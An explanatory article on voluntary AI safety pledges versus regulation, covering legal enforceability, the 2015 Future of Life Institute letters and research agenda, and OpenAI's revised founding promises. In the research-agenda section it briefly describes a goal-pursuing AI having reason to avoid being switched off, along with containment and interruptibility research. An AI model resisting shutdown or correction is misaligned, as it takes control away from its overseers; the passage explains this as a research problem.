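# Voluntary AI safety initiatives and government regulation, from the 2015 open letter and OpenAI to 2026

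## What counts as a voluntary commitment and what counts as regulation

Voluntary AI safety initiatives are promises that researchers and companies make, without being legally required to, about how they will build and release artificial intelligence. Government regulation addresses many of the same issues through duties that a public authority sets and can punish people for ignoring. Since 2015, much of the effort to make the most capable AI systems safe has been voluntary, through open letters, company charters, pledges to governments, and safety policies that companies publish. Governments got involved later, some through new statutes and some through older powers. The two forms overlap because a court can sometimes enforce a voluntary promise.

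The promises mainly concern misuse (such as using a model to mount a cyberattack or work towards a biological weapon), accidents, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, groups accidents and loss of control as malfunctions and classes effects on jobs and human autonomy separately as systemic risks.

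### The terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time, so a model can lose the label as more capable ones are released.

A document that imposes duties needs a precise definition of what it covers, because that definition can decide who has promised anything at all. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records how the scope of one pledge changed between July and September 2023. The first version covered only models more powerful than any then released. The second covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company that trailed the leaders therefore had almost no obligations under the first version, while the second applied to its next flagship. Legislators can also define coverage by computing power. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, the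 state's frontier AI law, identifies developers by the very large amount they use. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, and a company can measure it before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a rough guide to danger.

A developer is a company or laboratory that trains frontier models. Many firms sell products that run on somebody else's model, and a promise that makes sense for a developer may require little of them. For example, a pledge to guard model weights protects the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them has the model, but a firm that trains no models may have little to guard. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that pledges name the kind of company they apply to.

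A voluntary commitment is a public promise about conduct that no law required the promiser to make. An example is a supermarket chain's announcement that it will stop selling eggs from caged hens by a certain date. The word "voluntary" describes only how the promise began, not what happens if the chain still sells those eggs after that date while keeping the announcement on its website.

Self-regulation means rules that an industry or company writes, checks and enforces for itself. *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008), a statement from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, adds that these schemes have no formal government oversight and usually no explicit legal backstop, although general law still applies to their members. British advertising outside television and radio works this way. The industry writes the advertising codes and pays for the system, according to *Self-regulation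 and co-regulation* by the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). The ASA, an independent body that the industry set up, investigates complaints and rules on whether an advertisement must be changed or withdrawn. The system still has some legal backing, because the ASA can refer an advertiser who keeps breaking the codes to Trading Standards, which enforces consumer law locally.

In co-regulation, industry helps write or run the rules and a government can enforce them. One example is British television and radio advertising, where the ASA has also done the daily work since November 2004, under contract from Ofcom. An industry committee writes the broadcast code, but Ofcom must approve major changes, keeps overall legal responsibility, and can act against a broadcaster that the ASA refers to it. The ASA says such referrals are extremely rare. That could mean that the threat of referral deters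 broadcasters from breaking the rules, or that the rules are easy to follow.

State regulation consists of duties that a public authority sets and backs with legal penalties. A speed limit, for example, applies to drivers whether or not they agree to it, the police check speeds, and drivers who exceed the limit are fined.

Ofcom distinguished these models because it had to decide when to trust an industry to set its own rules. It concluded that self-regulation is most likely to work when the industry as a whole wants the problem solved, can set clear objectives, and would reach a solution that also meets the public's needs. It is unlikely to work when individual companies gain by staying out, or by joining and then ignoring the code. In a later note, reprinted in the UK Parliament's *Media convergence* (2013), Ofcom says that co-regulation copes better with such tensions because a backstop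 body can impose sanctions, and that statutory regulation is usually preferable where commercial and public interests clearly diverge. An industry can meet some of the conditions for self-regulation but not others. For example, all AI developers may want to avoid disasters, while each still stands to gain from releasing its own model first.

### From a signed statement to a statute

Between a bare declaration and a law with fines lie several intermediate forms. In rough order of legal force, they run as follows.

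1. A signed statement. People put their names to a belief or an aim. There is often nothing definite to check, and the only cost of ignoring it is embarrassment.
2. A company charter. The promise now belongs to an organisation that goes on making decisions. Much depends on where the text sits. A company can rewrite a "charter" that exists only as a web page whenever it likes, whereas changes to its legal founding documents need a formal procedure and sometimes an official's consent.
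3. A pledge to a government. Someone with power has heard the promise and can complain, withhold contracts or propose a law. The pledge itself usually carries no penalty, and Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary measures often lack any mechanism for monitoring whether companies carry them out.
4. An industry code with outside checks. A body other than the company decides whether the company has complied, as the ASA does for a poster or a newspaper advertisement.
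5. A code that counts as evidence of legal compliance. The duty comes from a statute, and the code describes one accepted way to meet it.
6. A statute with fines. The duty, the inspector and the penalty all come from public law.

The fifth form, an optional code with legal weight, is the least familiar, though British workplaces have long used it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, approves codes of practice with a minister's consent. According to the HSE (2024), an employer who follows such a code does enough to comply with the law on the matters it covers. An employer may use another method, but if prosecutors show in court that the employer did not follow the relevant part of the code, the employer must prove compliance in some other way or be found at fault. The European Union's AI Act also has a code that makes compliance easier to prove, though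 on different terms.

The order is by legal force, which can differ from practical effect. A statute that no agency has the staff to enforce may change behavior less than an industry code whose signatories fear expulsion.

### How a promise can bind without a new law

Existing law protects particular people, namely consumers, the other party to a contract, and investors. Whether a safety promise is legally binding therefore depends heavily on whom the company made it to.

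Consumer law reaches furthest, since it can cover statements to the public at large. In the United States the main enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal agency with power over unfair or deceptive business conduct. Under its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. A safety promise easily meets the materiality requirement, because the FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material. Vagueness is the harder problem. The FTC generally leaves alone obvious exaggeration that ordinary people do not take seriously, along with honestly held opinions that consumers recognise as opinions. These exceptions probably cover "We care deeply about safety", but not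 "We test every model for dangerous abilities before release", which is a statement of fact about conduct.

In 2023, the law firm Kelley Drye's commentary *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* applied this reasoning to AI pledges. It argued that the FTC can act on a promise made in a blog post or at a public event as well as one in the terms of service. It also argued that the FTC looks at the overall impression on an ordinary reader, so loose wording protects companies less. The FTC has already brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. Kelley Drye concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have tested the theory less often than the number of cases would suggest.

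Only the FTC can sue under the FTC Act. State attorneys general have similar powers under state law, and many states let consumers sue as well. After a first deceptive statement, the FTC typically seeks an order to stop, and fines follow if the company breaks it.

The FTC's priorities matter as much as its powers, because it chooses which cases to bring. On July 1, 2026, it proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer their systems' outputs against consumers' reasonable expectations. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* notes that the proposal expressly denies AI products any exemption from the deception rule and is not yet final. Holland & Knight (2026) describe its target as the distortion of a system's answers for undisclosed ends. The proposal is not aimed at broken safety promises, although the same legal test would cover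 them.

European law deals with codes of conduct directly and is stricter about wording. Under *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), a trader misleads consumers by breaking a code it claims to follow if the commitment is verifiable and firm rather than aspirational, and if the breach is likely to change a consumer's decision. The UK has kept a close equivalent. *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), the British government's guidance, gives the example of a trader who displays the logo of a sustainable-wood code but sells hardwood from endangered rainforests. The code flatly forbids such wood, the claim can be checked, and buyers would probably care. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's main consumer enforcer, can impose fines of up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Consumers can also seek redress themselves for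 certain infringements.

A safety policy that one developer writes for itself may not count as a code, since a code in the European Union directive is a set of rules that traders agree to follow in a particular practice or sector. The directive's general ban on misleading consumers about "the extent of the trader's commitments" could still apply to it.

The weakness of all these consumer rules is that they apply only when a company's conduct doesn't match its statements. A company that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it has usually removed the mismatch.

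To be enforceable as a contract, a pledge must be part of an agreement with reasonably definite terms, and in common-law countries each side must normally give something in exchange. A pledge to the world at large tends to fail because nobody gives anything in return. The same words in a contract with a customer or a government buyer would be binding, and the other party could sue for its losses or occasionally for an order to perform. Outsiders can sue only in limited circumstances, chiefly where the contract was meant to benefit them. American courts will sometimes enforce a promise without any exchange if the promiser should have expected someone to rely on it, and that person did so and was harmed as a result.

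Charity law matters in AI chiefly because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. A charity must use its assets for the purpose in its governing documents, so a safety mission in those documents can limit what its directors do with money, technology or a subsidiary. In the United States, the state attorney general usually brings the lawsuit to enforce that purpose. Members of the public generally cannot sue, and donors can do so only in narrow circumstances.

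Securities law covers statements to investors. An American investor who sues for fraud must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that a reasonable investor would find important, and that the investor relied on it in buying or selling shares and lost money as a result. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal market regulator, can sue without proving reliance or loss. Listed companies have some protection for forecasts and plans that carry proper warnings, which helps a company whose safety promise is about the future. Someone who is harmed by a company's AI model but never traded its shares has no claim under securities law.

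That person would have to sue for negligence, and a voluntary standard can matter in such a case even if the company never signed it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that American courts judge carelessness by what is reasonable, not simply by what is common in the industry. A published framework, such as the AI risk guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, could therefore help a court decide what a careful developer would have done. The injured person must still prove that the carelessness caused the harm, and can normally sue only after the harm has happened, so negligence law is poorly suited to enforcing a promise to prevent catastrophes.

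### Five questions for any promise or rule

Labels such as "pledge", "accord" and "framework" give little idea of where an arrangement falls in this range. It is more useful to ask the same plain questions of each one. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, used this method on six AI governance arrangements, with questions from political theory, and acknowledged that another analyst could fairly reach different ratings on the borderline cases. Five simpler questions are enough to compare a letter with a law:

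- Who wrote the terms?
- What exactly is promised or required?
- Who checks?
- What follows a breach?
- Who can change the terms?

On the second question, Wang and colleagues offer the useful suggestion that a commitment should state its specific goal and what evidence would show that the company has met it. The third and fourth questions correspond roughly to the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, which Rost uses. It requires that others can see the conduct and that a competent body can demand an explanation and impose consequences. The fifth question is easy to overlook, but it may be the most important one for voluntary promises.

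Suppose a fictional developer, Alder Labs, posts this pledge on its website: "We will test every new frontier model for dangerous abilities before release, and we will not release a model that we consider unsafe."

Alder's own staff wrote the pledge, and the company can change it by editing a web page. The first half promises pre-deployment testing and is fairly definite about when the tests happen and which models they cover, though one afternoon of testing for one ability would arguably satisfy it. The second half promises much less than it seems to, because it depends on Alder's own opinion. Nobody outside the company checks whether Alder keeps either half. The pledge names no consequence for a breach, but if Alder released an untested model while the page was still up, the FTC could plausibly call the first half deceptive. The second half would be much harder to challenge, because the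 FTC would need evidence that Alder did not believe its own judgment.

Alder could strengthen the pledge by naming the abilities and publishing the tests. It could replace "that we consider unsafe" with an if-then commitment, which is a promise to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, if a model shows a stated capability. It could also commission a third-party audit and give ninety days' public notice before weakening any term. The pledge would still be voluntary, but outsiders could tell whether Alder had kept it and would have time to object before the terms changed.

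Now suppose a legislature passes a law that requires every developer to publish a safety policy and fines any developer that breaks its own. Alder's pledge becomes a legal duty, even though its wording hasn't changed. The state now decides the consequences of breaking the pledge, but Alder still writes it and, unless the law provides otherwise, can change it.

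## The 2015 open letter on AI research

On January 11, 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter was a signed statement, the type of initiative with the least legal force. Its signatories agreed that this research was worth doing but did not promise to do anything. The letter still mattered because leading AI researchers signed it and research funding followed within days.

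### The Puerto Rico conference and the letter

The letter came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on the economic effects of AI, on how and when researchers might create human-level AI, and on the law of autonomous systems. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, spoke at a session on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI system could improve itself so fast that it far surpasses human abilities. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), roughly 70 researchers came. The organisers invited no journalists and asked participants not to repeat one another's remarks without permission.

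Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey wrote the first drafts of the letter and the research document attached to it, according to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose staff attended the Puerto Rico conference. Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, Tegmark is an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, and Dewey was then a researcher at Oxford.

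The four-paragraph letter is mostly optimistic, and its strongest wording about risk is "potential pitfalls". It describes two decades of progress in areas such as speech recognition and self-driving vehicles, and explains that once such systems make money, even small improvements attract more investment. It says the benefits might include an end to disease and poverty. The signatories recommend more research on making AI beneficial as well as capable, on the principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

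All three founders of DeepMind signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), as did the heads of research at Google and Microsoft and the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, Stephen Hawking, and several people who went on to found or run AI laboratories. The letter's mild wording probably helped it attract people with different views of the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned about superintelligent machines, signed it, and so did Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter and told Popular Science that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us".

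The number of signatures grew quickly. Over 70 people had signed by January 11, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* gives a count of more than 4,000 for January 18. When *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter in its Winter 2015 issue, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor counted nearly 7,000 at press time. The institute's page showed 11,251 in 2026. The later totals are a poor guide to expert opinion because, according to the magazine's editor, the signatories included artists, filmmakers and philosophers as well as computer scientists.

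The same page dates the letter October 28, 2015, more than nine months late. The institute's original announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), is dated January 11. The institute does not explain the later date, but it is probably when the current web page was created. The institute's announcement of research grants is also dated October 28, above a dateline of July 1, and a letter on weapons that it released in July 2015 is dated February 2016.

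### The research agenda

The document attached to the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), is much more specific than the letter itself. It divides the work into short-term and long-term priorities and mostly poses questions without answering them.

The short-term part begins with economics. One question is which jobs machines will take over, in what order, and what that will do to the wages of less skilled workers. Another is whether measures such as GDP per head would still capture how well off people are in a heavily automated economy.

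"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the document accompanying the letter, also covers law and ethics. It gives the example that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might still face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths. Its research questions include which liability rules would let society have the safer cars, how to protect privacy, how a car should weigh a small risk to a person against near-certain damage to property, and whether autonomous weapons could be defined precisely enough to ban them.

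Russell and his co-authors also treat regulation as a subject for research. They mention a legal scholar's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission without endorsing it. They also suggest criteria for judging any policy, including whether authorities could verify compliance and enforce the policy, and whether it could adapt as circumstances changed.

The rest of the short-term agenda is computer science research under four headings, and the long-term agenda uses the same four headings for more capable systems.

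- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification ("Did I build the system right?"). The short-term model is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers had checked mathematically against its specification. Robots are harder to verify because their designers only partly know the surroundings in which they will act. In the long term, a system might rewrite itself and need to prove that its successor is safe. Gödel's incompleteness theorem gets in the way, because a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly vouch for another system like itself.
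- Validity means ensuring that a system which meets its specification does not still behave badly ("Did I build the right system?"). A proof shows only that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the behavior will satisfy certain requirements. The assumptions may be false, or the requirements may be badly chosen. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could keep emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt. The long-term version concerns human values, which nobody knows how to write down in full. One possible approach is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by watching what they do.
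- Security means keeping intruders from manipulating a system. In the short term this involves removing the kind of software flaw behind Heartbleed, a bug that exposed many websites in 2014. In the long term the threat may come from the AI system itself, and researchers would need to design containers that can hold it.
- Control means that people can still intervene once a system is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"). The short-term example is handing the wheel back and forth between a self-driving car and its driver. In the long term, a system pursuing a goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then finish the task. The document calls systems without this tendency "corrigible" and suggests research on how to build them.

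Russell and colleagues defended the long-term half by comparing it to home insurance. People insure their houses even though a fire is unlikely, and a modest research budget is likewise justified if the risk is not negligible. They added that experts have a poor record of ruling things out. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The insurance argument is persuasive for a modest research budget, but it doesn't show whether a more burdensome precaution, such as slowing the technology down, would be justified.

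### Where the money went

On January 15, four days after the letter appeared, Musk announced a donation of $10 million to the institute for research grants. In the institute's later announcement, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) attributes the gift to the agreement that the letter had revealed. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," Musk said at the time. But Musk had attended the conference and was already an adviser to the Cambridge centre, so he might well have made the gift without the letter.

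The institute held an open competition and on July 1 announced 37 winning teams from nearly 300 applicants. Musk's donation supplied up to $6 million for this round. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000 after concluding that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). The two sums total just under $7.2 million, close to the $7.1 million in the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017). The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists a total of $6.5 million for the same 37 recipients and does not explain the difference.

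Three of the projects developed ways for AI systems to learn human preferences from behavior. Others dealt with systems that explain their decisions, the economic effects of AI, and self-modifying machines. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports $136,000 for a study of human control over weapons and $1.5 million for a policy research centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge. One of the smaller grants, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, a project that studies when human-level AI might arrive (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). The grant paid for most of a part-time researcher's work for a year.

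By the end of 2016, the Future of Life Institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the grants. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, one of the best known, addressed the control problem directly. In it, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind described how to train a reward-learning system to disregard its operators' interruptions as it learns, so that it gains no reason to avoid them. Other papers on the list are less closely related to safety. One, on a method called Monte Carlo tree search, helps AI systems look further ahead when choosing actions, which would be useful to any developer.

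The best assessment of the programme is the Open Philanthropy Project's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), although it is not independent. Dewey, who had helped draft the research agenda and run the competition, by then worked for the funder and supplied many of the judgments. Dewey thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and another nine were promising enough that the funder might have supported them itself. Eight more grants had gone to people who would probably have done similar work anyway. The funder had also become more worried that academics might relabel their existing research as safety research to win grants.

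The same review contains the clearest evidence that the letter influenced a government body. An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to the letter's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. The reviewers suspected that the letter was also connected to a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but they had no specific evidence.

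The letter's other effects are hard to separate from those of other events at the time. Conn (2015), reviewing the year for the institute, wrote that few AI researchers had worried about safety at the start of 2015 and that this changed quickly. Besides the letter, Conn credited the growing popularity of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the conference, and a stream of articles quoting Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates. The letter did not mention testing, so it cannot be credited with later safety testing at the companies whose researchers signed it.

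### What the signatories did not ask for

The 2015 open letter set no duties, so there was nothing to check or breach. A signatory could have released an untested system the next day without contradicting it. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown or a law.

The letter deliberately did not call for a slowdown. In December 2015 Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called people with concerns about AI safety Luddites. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied that their goal was "not to slow down AI research" but to ensure that it could continue. They thought an accident that destroyed public confidence was more likely to hold the field back than safety research. GiveWell, the programme's second funder, listed "counterproductive regulation" among the risks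 of drawing attention to the subject, although it expected the grants to make such regulation less likely on balance.

Some researchers disliked the alarm around the letter more than its contents. In *Rise of the Machines*, Michael Littman (2015), a computer scientist at Brown University, objected to headlines about scientists pledging to protect humanity from machines and called enslavement or destruction by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction". Littman argued that faster chips are increasingly expensive to make, and that many problems associated with intelligence probably have no fast exact solution, with people getting by on rough approximations. The second point is weaker than it looks, because a machine can approximate too, and would only need to do so better than people. Littman shared some of the signatories' short-term concerns, such as trading algorithms crashing the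 economy.

### The weapons letter of July 2015

Six months later, many of the same people backed the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which Russell and the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh presented on July 28 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter calls for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention and are "beyond meaningful human control". Its definition excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because people choose their targets.

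The signatories argued for a ban on autonomous weapons because they expected an arms race if any major military power pushed ahead with developing them. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so the signatories expected them to become cheap and eventually reach terrorists and dictators. They also noted that chemists and biologists had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The proposed ban would bind governments, but the researchers made no commitments of their own.

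Some researchers objected to the demand for a ban. Jai Galliott, who studies military robots and had once supported the campaign against them, called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless" in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015). Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, did not rule out a ban but thought it premature, because such weapons might kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do (Georgia Tech, *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature*, 2015). Euronews (2015) also counted the roboticist Rodney Brooks among the opponents, based on a blog post calling AI a tool and not a threat, but Brooks had written it in November 2014, before either letter existed.

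The Future of Life Institute says the weapons letter contributed to the United Nations' decision to set up a group of government experts on the subject. Governments did not agree to start developing international rules until November 2026, and they left open whether the rules would be binding ("U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty", The Science Diplomat, November 2026).

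### Later letters

From 2023 the Future of Life Institute's letters about AI in general also asked for restrictions. In March 2023 it called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute lists 31,810 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused. That October the institute and the youth group Encode Justice asked for three specific US policies in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. A statement released in October 2025 went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It had 134,015 signatures on the institute's page in 2026. Tegmark's own emphasis had also shifted by February 2026, when he said that safety must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and urged lawmakers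 to write limits into law.

By then other groups, including people inside the companies, were organising letters. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared four letters published between July and October 2026. In the first, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help "buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight. Two others set out conditions for independent evaluation of AI systems, and the fourth called for oversight grounded in human rights. Jason Pielemeier, whose organisation helped lead the project behind the fourth letter, found that all four treated independent oversight as essential. But few people signed more than one, and the organisers worked separately. In November 2026 another group of signatories criticised one company, Anthropic, by name.

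## OpenAI's founding promises and what became of them

In early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman argued in *Machine intelligence, part 2* that the United States and every other country should regulate the development of "superhuman machine intelligence". He was then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. The signatories of the January open letter had asked only for research. Altman generally thought governments over-regulated technology, but he made an exception where human survival was at stake.

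He proposed five measures.

1. Governments would watch progress. They would look for groups that were training such a system or already using one, and companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do.
2. Developers would have to guard against accidents. Past a certain point they might have to work only on computers cut off from any network, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code.
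3. The first superhuman system would have to follow rules against harming humanity. It could detect rival systems but not act against them, and otherwise it should have no effect on the world.
4. Groups that complied would receive generous research funding, especially for safety.
5. Governments would work out a longer-term plan for living alongside such machines.

Altman admitted that nobody knew how to carry out the third measure, and he doubted that the safeguards in the second would prevent more than accidental errors. He wanted a new agency to do the work because he thought the US government had lost the technology industry's trust. He expected the rules to work partly through financing, since most investors and large companies avoid breaking major laws. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, commented on drafts of the post.

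No government set up such an agency that year. OpenAI's leaders returned to the idea in May 2023, after ChatGPT had made the company famous. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. It would audit the most powerful AI projects and could restrict their deployment, while models below a high threshold would need no licence or audit. They suggested that companies could start by voluntarily doing some of what the authority might later require. In November 2026 OpenAI also proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.

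### The nonprofit of December 2015

Altman, Elon Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and several other engineers and researchers announced OpenAI on December 11, 2015. OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company that would work to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

The founders reasoned that human-level AI might arrive with little warning, and that it would then be important for a leading laboratory to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. A laboratory without shareholders could do that, and could also spread the technology widely so that no single company controlled it. This theory depended on the laboratory being among the leaders, and staying there turned out to cost far more than donors gave.

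According to the announcement, Musk, Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud division and other backers had committed $1 billion, although OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Musk had pressed for the large figure and promised to cover whatever the others did not, according to emails that OpenAI published in March 2024. OpenAI says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million, and The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts it at about $44 million. By any of these figures, the donors gave well under a fifth of the $1 billion.

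The wording of OpenAI's founding statement is slightly uncertain. On its own page, OpenAI hopes AI will be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In the copy that Conn (2015) posted for the Future of Life Institute on the same day, in *OpenAI Announced*, the sentence ends "as is possible safely". A critic who quoted the sentence that month also left out "safely", so OpenAI may have changed the wording within days.

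### Scott Alexander's objection to openness

That critic was Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had followed the debate about superintelligence. In his Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?*, he imagined a race between two developers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and is willing to test for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral would win if the two were otherwise equal. The hope had been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and provide a lead. If Dr. Good publishes everything, that lead disappears, and the most careless developer in the world can finish first.

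Altman and Musk had already answered a milder version of this worry in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, who asked whether an open laboratory would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and that many AI systems together could contain the occasional bad actor. He said a single system vastly more powerful than anything else would be more dangerous. Alexander objected that this answer assumed somebody, good or evil, would be able to control a superhuman system, which nobody yet knew how to do.

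Alexander's case depends on the assumptions that AI could go from modest to superhuman ability very quickly and that controlling it is hard. He accepted that openness helps to prevent a monopoly if progress is slow and control is easy. But he thought governments could deal with a monopoly in the usual ways, such as breaking up the company, whereas nobody could undo a catastrophe.

Sutskever responded in January 2016, after someone had sent Musk the essay, in a private email that OpenAI later published. He largely accepted the argument about a fast takeoff and wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He said "Open" meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought publishing everything was the right strategy for a while, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". So within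 a month of the announcement, at least two founders understood the promise of openness more narrowly than an ordinary reader would have.

### Openness

OpenAI openly revised what it had said about publishing and profit. On the available evidence, it broke its pledge of computing power. It has never acted on its promise to help a safer rival. A nonprofit board still controls the company, under an arrangement that state officials helped to shape.

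OpenAI's written promise about openness was fairly weak. It said in 2015 that it would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Altman went further in the Levy interview, saying that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

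The first real test came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text. OpenAI withheld the full model weights because of possible misuse, released larger versions in stages, and published the whole model that November. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman calls the concern "a misplaced worry" but says it led OpenAI to its strategy of releasing systems gradually and learning from how people use them.

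By March 2023, OpenAI had stopped publishing many basic facts about its main models. Its GPT-4 technical report omitted the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition as well as safety. The company's charter had given only safety and security as reasons for publishing less. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2, but it has not released the weights of its most capable models.

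### Freedom from the need for profit

The founders were discussing a for-profit company within two years of starting OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers argued at the 2026 trial that Musk had pushed for one in 2017 on the condition that he control it, and left when the others refused. Brockman's private journal from November 2017 was awkward for OpenAI. According to The Next Web, he wrote that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it planned to become a benefit corporation a few months later.

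In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of their money, 100 times for those in the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, OpenAI described the cap as a safety measure, saying that without one it might have an incentive to pursue unlimited profit and release something catastrophically dangerous. A cap of 100 times still left a great deal of profit to pursue, and the restructuring of October 2025 replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares.

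OpenAI's mission statement changed too. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the versions in OpenAI's annual tax filings, where American nonprofits describe their mission. The 2024 version is a single sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, without the earlier language about safety and about not needing financial returns. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the loss of the word "safely" with the change to a for-profit structure. The shorter statement gives a court or a regulator less to hold the company to, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI does less safety work.

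OpenAI publicly announced its 2019 and 2025 revisions to this promise. Musk went to court over whether the founders could lawfully revise it after taking donations. Shares held by the general public would add to the commercial pressure. According to *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026), OpenAI ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026, citing safety concerns.

### The promise to help a safer rival

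In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of developing such systems could become a race with no time for precautions. A typical trigger for the promise would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements.

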